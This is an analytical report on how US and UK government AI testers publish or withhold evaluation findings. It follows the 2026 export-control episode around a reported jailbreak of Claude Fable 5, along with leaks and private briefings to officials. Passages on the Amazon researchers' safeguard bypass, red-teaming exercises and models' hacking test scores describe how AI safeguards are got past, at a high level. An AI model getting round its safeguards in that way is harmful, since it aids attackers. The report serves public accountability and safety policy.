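Two governments test unreleased American models, the United States through CAISI and Britain through AISI. Taxpayers fund both and neither has a product to sell, so they may have more reason to inform the public than an auditor hired by the developer. They also have reasons to withhold findings, because they depend on voluntary access, much as METR does, and some of what they learn would help an attacker. AISI still publishes a fair number of its findings, but CAISI has published no full report on a pre-release test of an American model since December 2024.

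### What developers hand over

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, as Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from across government may take part. A finding about an unreleased model can therefore reach officials in several agencies before the public has heard of the model.

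"Reduced safeguards" can mean more than one thing. When CAISI tested three American models for a comparison in July 2026, it used versions with outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. The models still had the refusals they had learned in training, so they were not the "helpful only" versions that AISI asks for, and the scores may understate what they can do.

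AISI also has far more money and staff than CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from July 2026, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and the Associated Press later put it at about eight times. The figures differ because the Associated Press counted only the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress each year, while Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan.

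### How AISI publishes

Many of AISI's findings first appear in developers' system cards. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. This gets findings to readers early, but the developer decides how much space each finding gets.

AISI also publishes its own reports on named models, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In other reports it omits the names. A post from May 2024 covered five models already in public use and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models and described how fast model abilities were growing, without identifying which model achieved which result.

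Leaving models unnamed probably lets AISI publish results that a developer would never allow next to its product's name. Such results are useful to a minister who wants to know how soon hacking by AI will become a serious problem, but much less useful to a hospital choosing between two models. The developer whose model did worst also faces no consequences.

Finally, UK AISI publishes joint reports with CAISI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the model. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. They also gave it 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi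 K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any program on the target.

The report's text names Kimi K3 but compares it with a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which reached step 28.5 on average and achieved the most serious outcome on 20 of the 41 browser tasks. Readers can tell roughly how large the gap is, but because the text gives only an average for the group, they can't tell how the U.S. models differ or which one poses the greatest hacking risk.

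### Eight reports, two of them on American models

NIST said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that "remain unreleased". CAISI had published five evaluations by then and published three more later.

| Model | Developer | Report | Tested before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US | November 2024, with AISI | Yes |
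| o1 | OpenAI, US | December 2024, with AISI | Yes |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | September 2025 | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | After tests in November 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | May 2026 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | July 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026, with AISI | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | After its release in August 2026 | No |

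The count leaves out posts on testing methods and a 2025 post on working with American developers. Counting from the list of posts on NIST's website gives a lower number because the list omits Kimi K2 Thinking.

CAISI published only five of the "more than 40" evaluations that NIST counted, and just two of those dealt with a model before its release. The rest were not necessarily secret reports about unreleased models. NIST's figure follows a sentence that mentions tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so an unknown share of the 40 concerned models that were already on sale. Some may have been quick checks not worth writing up.

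There is an innocent explanation for why most of the published evaluations cover Chinese models. Their developers usually publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anybody can download and run them. CAISI needed no permission from Z.ai to run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and it did not have to observe a contract or protect an unannounced product. It has to do both when it tests an unreleased OpenAI model, so even a tester with no interest in politics would publish more about Chinese models.

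A sceptic might doubt that confidentiality explains everything, since it did not stop CAISI from publishing figures on American models in an appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On the browser tasks, which score a model by how far it gets towards a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. CAISI tested the American models with the outer safeguards off, and it must have judged that its agreements allowed it to publish the scores.

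In that report, the 57% is used to show how far China is behind. It is also a government measurement of how well an American model can attack a browser that billions of people use. It would have been the headline of a report on Mythos Preview, but it appears in a technical appendix about a Chinese model, so readers who skip the appendix won't see it.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models look careful. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI tried it on a private software test, which the model could not have seen in training, and found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Its wider conclusions are consistent across reports. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* described DeepSeek's models as lagging on performance,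 cost and security, and in May 2026 CAISI put the American lead at roughly eight months.

A person who knew CAISI only from its publications since 2025 would think the danger comes from Chinese models with weak safeguards. The findings in those reports may well be right, but nobody can use them to judge whether the next American model is safe to release, which is what a pre-deployment evaluation is meant to determine.

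### The red-teaming report of January 2025

NIST had held back test results before. In October 2024, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, it took part in a two-day red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Wired reported in August 2025 that the participants had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data. They also found that parts of NIST's own guidance on AI risks were too vague to use.

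A report on the exercise was ready around the end of the Biden administration, but NIST never published it. According to Wired's sources, it was one of several AI documents that NIST withheld for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The usual reasons for secrecy were weak, because the systems under attack included Meta's Llama, which anyone could download, and the companies had agreed to take part. If the sources are right, officials didn't need an order to withhold the report, because they expected the new administration to dislike it.

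### The order of 2 June and the halt

In June 2026, by contrast, there reportedly was an instruction. It followed Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June and which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create two things:

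- a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at hacking, and lets the director of the NSA decide which of them count as "covered frontier models";
- a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, under nondisclosure terms.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. It does not mention CAISI, and it lists NIST's director only among the people the three agencies must consult. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

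Classified findings are harder to publish than findings covered by an NDA. A developer can always release an evaluator from its contract, as Anthropic has done for parts of METR's work, but it cannot declassify the NSA's conclusions about its model. The classified process covers only hacking, though, so it is no reason to withhold findings about biology or about a model that deceives its users.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* retells the story. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman told it only that numerous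 agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A foreign intelligence service can use a public report that ranks models by hacking ability to identify which one is most worth stealing. If the report also describes what kinds of systems a model can break into, attackers may read it before the owners of those systems have fixed them. There is also a case for having one agency decide what to release when several are testing the same models.

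These arguments justify delaying some reports and cutting others, but not stopping all of them, because a report can give a model's overall standing without explaining how to carry out an attack, as CAISI's own reports do. Some officials also objected because they believed the order was giving a new group the work that CAISI already did.

One objection came from Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina who supported the order's aims. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with it (Senator Budd's office, 2026). But he asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI, through its work on DeepSeek, had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese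 models.

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 report three weeks later, on 17 July, and reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. Budd's letter may have helped, or the pause may never have applied to Chinese models. The published reports were of the type he had singled out for praise, and none was about an American model.

The halt therefore took away less of what CAISI had been publishing than the news coverage suggested, since its last full report on a pre-release test of an American model was already 18 months old. The larger loss was probably what CAISI might have published next. It had just signed agreements giving it access to models from five large American developers, and in the same month Anthropic had to withdraw two models under an export-control order. An independent account of what those models could do would have been very useful to anyone judging that order.

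### The framework and the lawsuit

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had meanwhile sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. Cairncross's office then sent the non-profit a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early November, the lawsuit had not produced the framework.

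Parts of the framework may be sensitive. If it states how capable a hacking model must be before the NSA designates it, a foreign developer might learn from that. The government could redact those passages and release the rest, as Anthropic does with its risk reports.

Publishing the framework's nondisclosure terms would help people interpret a system card that mentions no government test, though it would not reveal any findings. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer would be free to mention a test, as was the case with OpenAI's contracts before the company published excerpts.

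### Britain's turn to wait

CAISI was silent about American models, so AISI was the main government source of public findings on them. But on 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from Cairncross's office.

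A senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The security argument is better than the one for stopping publication. A model that is very good at finding flaws will find them in American hospitals and power stations, and each additional copy or account gives someone another chance to steal or misuse it. A delay of a few weeks would leave time to fix the worst flaws.

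The effect on AISI's testing depends on how long the American review takes. AISI often has only a week or two with a model before release, so a short delay can use up all of that time. AISI can still test the model after release, but its findings would come too late to change the safeguards at launch or appear in the original system card. It would also be odd to treat AISI mainly as a security risk, since CAISI had published a joint report with it only two months earlier.

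Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. The company said that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. There is no comparable report of a particular OpenAI model that AISI did not receive.

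On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters' account, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), added that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. The reversal did not give AISI a right of access. It still has to ask each developer, and developers now know that the US government may object.

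### Who CAISI answers to

In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and his successor resigned after a few months. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who did not want to be named, reported that officials at the centre, by then called CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), quoted no denial, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

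Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A better-funded centre could run more tests and give officials better advice while the public learned less. Outsiders would struggle to notice if someone softened a finding before publication, though there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

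The Associated Press also overstated the case when it wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Besides the three reports on Chinese models, NIST's website lists a document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The public still cannot read what the government found when it tested American developers' models.

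## Private briefings to officials

Officials also learn about AI models from people outside government who call them, meet with them or demonstrate a model. In June 2026, a few phone calls about a test by Amazon's researchers led the Trump administration to issue an order that took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline within about a day. Amazon had not published the researchers' report, and very few people outside the two companies had read it.

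### Why people brief officials in private

A phone call can, within hours, reach someone with the power to act, while a published report may need weeks of checking and legal review. Privacy also makes sense when a finding would help attackers, because they could use a public account of how to get past a model's safeguards until the developer fixes the weakness. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their warnings private. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Publicly attacking its partner's new product would have been awkward. When reporters asked about the calls, Amazon replied that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

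Meetings give officials more time for questions, but the conversation can stay very general. An article on the website of Rep. Min's office describes a quiet gathering for members of Congress where the experts and industry leaders all stressed AI's vast and growing abilities. A congressman asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Demonstrations are more concrete, since officials can watch a model break into a system. But the presenter chooses the example and may show the attempt that worked without saying how many failed.

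Private briefings tend to leave out the exact prompts, the number of attempts and the work that people did by hand. They often leave out the baseline too, and an official who hears that a model wrote attack code may not think to ask whether last year's model could do the same. Outside experts would ask, but they cannot check a claim they have never seen. In an emergency, chief executives and cabinet secretaries who did not run the test do much of the talking.

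### What Amazon tested

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block dangerous requests.

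According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of blocked abilities, while a narrow one opens up only a few. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic told the government several times about the planned launch and that the government did not object.

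Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 after its release, so their confidential finding was not a pre-deployment one. The model had been public for three days when the government acted. The researchers found that, given faulty software, Fable 5 would do some security work that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the model identified a number of flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

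Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the test on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

### The calls of 11 and 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding during a scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system, and Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The order that followed covered only Anthropic's models.

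Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Nobody has publicly named them or described their evidence. If the five had only heard about Amazon's test, their calls repeated Amazon's finding and did not independently confirm it.

The government may have checked Amazon's findings. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to examine them, and that the agency concluded the safeguards could be removed. The NSA had at most a day for the review. It was also not neutral, because it had been pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite.

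Officials spent hours on the phone with Anthropic on Friday, trying to get it to withdraw Fable 5. According to the company, at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

### The order and the verbal evidence

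A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology counts as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

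The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic wrote that evening that the government had "only given us verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. The company had a written report, but could say only that it believed the report was the basis for the order.

Anthropic therefore had to guess which claim it was answering. If officials had heard something worse from one of the other callers, a rebuttal of Amazon's report would have missed the point, and they might have taken it as evasive. Officials may also have had other worries. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

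### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem

The administration blames Anthropic for the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the government had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. An official complained of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

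A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that the first call was only a demand to take the model down, with no details.

Both sides could be describing the same conversations fairly honestly. Anthropic declined to withdraw the model when officials first asked and argued that the bypass was minor. An official who thought the danger was obvious could easily have taken that as a refusal. A written request stating the fault, the remedy and the deadline would have settled much of this argument, but neither side has produced one.

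### Who had read the report

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, is the main independent source on what the report contained. Anthropic gave her a copy and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the researchers had got the model to do the kind of defensive work that people who protect software need every day.

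Dozens of security professionals then signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes their argument that other models could do similar work.

| When | Claim | Who made it | Had they read Amazon's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | The bypass reached parts of Mythos that threaten national security | Amazon | Its researchers wrote it; how much Jassy had read is unknown |
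| 11–12 June | Fable 5 was a cause for concern | At least five other companies | Unknown |
| 11–12 June | The safeguards could be stripped away | The NSA, according to eWeek | It reportedly examined the findings, in an unknown form |
| 12 June | The bypass was narrow, and other models could do the same | Anthropic | Yes, if its copy was the report officials relied on |
| 13 June | The problem was serious, and Amodei refused to fix it | David Sacks | Unknown |
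| 13 June | The government's response was out of line with the report | Moussouris | Yes, Anthropic gave her a copy |
| Mid-June | The workaround opened the model's full hacking abilities | Fox Business, in an account that drew on administration officials | Unknown |
| 15 June | Fable 5 was not uniquely good at hacking | Signers of the open letter | No, apart from Moussouris |

Moussouris's reading deserves more weight than the letter, because the other signers relied on their general knowledge of such models. But Anthropic chose her, and nobody else could check her summary against the document she read. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her independence would be easier to accept if Amazon or the government had also chosen someone to read the document.

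### The return on 1 July

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By the next day several agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

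Anthropic had meanwhile given the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic listed, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also produce the single piece of code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it named the models, and Amazon could contradict it if the result were wrong.

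Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right, because the new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this. CAISI has not published the assessment, and officials had reportedly told it that same month to pause its public reports. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House.

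Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. His answers do not show whether CAISI tested Amazon's claim before the order or only afterwards.

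After this episode, more findings will probably go through private channels. Anthropic promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to show them its reports on misuse before publication, and it began drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Ma (2026), *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, that companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government.

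### The missing comparison

The fact most likely to have changed the decision was whether the bypass let Fable 5 do anything dangerous that older public models could not.

Officials and Anthropic compared different things. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That comparison is between whole models and supports an emergency order. It is the right one if the bypass unlocked everything Mythos could do. Anthropic compared only the work shown in Amazon's report. This narrower comparison supports a routine repair, and it is the right one if the bypass unlocked nothing beyond that work.

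A competent tester could have made quick progress on this by giving Amazon's examples to an older model and trying the same technique on a few tasks that only Mythos could complete. Failure on those tasks would not have proved the technique harmless, but it would have made the alarming interpretation much less likely. Amazon's report may have contained part of the answer, since Moussouris writes that the researchers also tried their requests on Mythos and a Claude Opus model. Nobody has said publicly whether Jassy mentioned this to Bessent.

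Anthropic told officials on Friday that other models could do the same. But Anthropic was the company with the most to lose, and the officials had no neutral confirmation. In a letter on 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked whether other public models had the same capability, who had done the technical evaluation, and whether the government had given Anthropic the factual basis for its concern (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

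A confirmed comparison might not have prevented the order, since several officials said they were reacting to Anthropic's attitude. But it would have made that attitude easier to forgive, because playing down a trivial fault is much less worrying than playing down a serious one.

### The case for acting before the facts are in

On Friday afternoon, the officials could not be sure the bypass was minor. They knew Anthropic itself had called such models' hacking skills too dangerous for general release. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had good financial reasons to stay quiet. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

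Leaving the tool online by mistake could also have done far more harm than withdrawing it needlessly. A needless withdrawal costs Anthropic money and deprives defenders of a useful tool, but the government can reverse it, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. Suppose, for illustration, that each day offline does 1 unit of harm, while each day online does 100 units if the bypass is as bad as officials feared. Withdrawal is then worthwhile whenever the chance of the bad case is above 1%. An official with a credible warning and no time to check it could reasonably have put the chance well above that.

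I find this a strong argument for a pause of a few days.

This argument is weaker as a defence of what followed. Once a comparison with older models has lowered the chance to below 1%, the same arithmetic favours restoring the model, yet Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. The need for speed also does not explain why officials gave Anthropic so little detail, since sending a document takes minutes.

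It also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and only trusted organisations could use it, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards adds little to the danger from it. Officials' separate worries about who had access to Mythos are a better explanation.

### An earlier warning that ended quietly

A few weeks before, officials had responded much more mildly to private information about Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations that would get access, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. (The company named in news reports said there was no basis for this.)

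Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (2026) reports that officials considered export controls then too, but held off after Anthropic revoked the company's access. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports a claim that the administration threatened controls, but a source close to Anthropic says Anthropic acted without any such threat.

The comparison is imperfect because this information concerned who could use the model and did not come from a test. But the same government was considering the same penalty against the same company, and it settled for the removal of one customer, most likely because the problem had a simple fix that officials could verify. In June, they reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

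The quiet settlement did not restore trust. According to Herrera and Nolan, The Washington Post reported that the growing list of Mythos users, and the Korean company's place on it, had damaged Anthropic's standing with national security officials. When Jassy called on 11 June to warn about Anthropic, some of the people weighing his warning already doubted the company.

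## Leaks and hints

Amazon took its finding directly to people who could act on it. Other confidential findings get out without anyone in authority choosing who sees them. A company may leave a file publicly accessible, or someone may give a document to a journalist. Testers talk to reporters on condition of anonymity, and insiders bound by an NDA hint publicly at findings.

| Route | What outsiders can check | What the source may gain | What the source risks |
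|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | Whether the text is genuine, if the company confirms it | Nothing intended, though the company may get publicity | Embarrassment and loss of control over timing |
| Deliberate leak of a document | Whether the text is genuine, but not what the leaker held back | A change of policy, or harm to a rival or an employer | A job, a lawsuit, future access to models |
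| Anonymous account to a reporter | The number and type of sources, and whether anyone confirms the story on the record | Pressure on the developer without an open quarrel | Exposure, if the details point to one person |
| Public hint | Who made it and when, but often not what it means | Attention, and sometimes a higher value for the employer's shares | Fairly little, because a breach is hard to prove |

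A leaked test report could tell the public more than the other three, because it might include the conditions and baselines needed to interpret a score. It also seems to be the rarest. There is no well-known case of a complete confidential evaluation of an unreleased model being leaked. Few people hold such a report, so the developer would have a short list of suspects, and an outside evaluator that leaked one would be unlikely to get another model to test. Even a genuine report would mislead readers if the leaker released one alarming test and withheld nine unremarkable ones.

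### The Claude Mythos drafts

The best-known leak about an unreleased model was apparently an accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to the public. The files were in the company's content management system, a program for storing and publishing web pages, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in. Fortune alerted Anthropic, which closed public access the same day and blamed "human error".

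One file was a draft blog post, with headings and a publication date, announcing a model called Claude Mythos. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the main passages. Anthropic had written that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to give early access to organisations that defend software, and to share what it learned about the risks.

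The company probably did not arrange the leak, even though the leak advertised its next product. The store also held plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, which a publicist would not have chosen to release.

An accidental leak has the advantage that nobody selected it to persuade readers. But this draft was a product announcement that Anthropic had written to persuade customers and the press.

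Fortune's account of the draft included Anthropic's conclusions about the model but no test scores. Anthropic claimed "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, but readers could not tell how much higher. They also did not learn which hacking tests the company had run, what tools the model had, or how often it failed. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to understand the risks "even beyond what we learn in our own testing", which suggests that it was still investigating them.

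Anthropic confirmed part of the story. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was testing a new model with early customers and had made "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity". The spokesperson called the model "a step change" and the most capable Anthropic had built, but did not repeat the claim that it was far ahead of every rival at hacking. "Meaningful advances" is a much weaker claim, and Anthropic described the files as early drafts, so readers could not tell whether the company still stood by the stronger wording.

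Professional readers disagreed. According to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*, analysts at the bank Berenberg expected "incremental" advances and thought the abilities under discussion were not new in principle. Without scores, their reading was as easy to defend as an alarmed one. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, with examples of the flaws it had found.

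### The fall in security companies' shares

On Friday 27 March, the day after the story, shares in the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell by between 5% and 11% (Nolan, 2026).

Some of the fall in security shares would have happened without any leak, because the broader market also fell that day. Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) describes investors worried about the war with Iran and a sharp rise in oil prices. The S&P 500 lost 1.7%, the Nasdaq lost 2.1%, and an index of software companies fell to its lowest level in almost a year.

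To estimate how much, an analyst would subtract the amount each share usually moves when the market moves. Suppose a security company's shares usually move one and a half times as far as the Nasdaq. The market alone would explain a fall of about 3.2%. If the shares fell 6%, 2.8 percentage points remain, and the analyst must check how often the shares move that much for no obvious reason. Seven companies falling together is stronger evidence than one, but not seven times stronger, because the same investors tend to buy and sell them as a group. Reporters also tend to name the companies that fell furthest.

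The leak probably did contribute to the fall in security shares. Quinn reports in *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* that they had also dropped on 23 February, after Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for flaws in software. They fell again in April after the official Mythos announcement, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

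Even so, the fall in cybersecurity stocks is very weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. Investors were asking whether AI would replace the products these companies sell, and a harmless but excellent repair tool could hurt the companies as much as a dangerous hacking tool. A more dangerous model might even help them. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* (2026) reports that two analysts told Bloomberg the market had drawn the wrong conclusion, and that one of them argued a real threat would increase the need for security experts. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a broker's note, blamed the leak but then described Claude Code Security, the tool from February, so some people who traded on the leak may have been unsure what had leaked.

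### Testers who spoke to the Financial Times

Anonymous accounts usually concern how a company ran its tests, and seldom the results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the main complaints:

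- GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, while testers had only days with o3, a new model that works through problems step by step.
- OpenAI had retrained only older, weaker models to see how much they could help someone make a biological weapon.
- OpenAI ran tests on checkpoints that it then went on developing, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI added that there was no agreed standard for the retraining tests and that it documented its methods openly.

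The reply defends short testing but does not contradict the claim that testing had become short. The defence is reasonable but limited. An automated test that takes a day can be as good as a manual one that took a month, but automation helps least with slow work such as expert probing.

The newspaper's eight sources had interests of their own, and readers could not question them. Testers nearly always want more time, and those who had enough were less likely to call a newspaper. The eight may also have been repeating one colleague's complaint. The reporters knew who the sources were and could allow for some of this, but readers had to rely on the newspaper's judgement.

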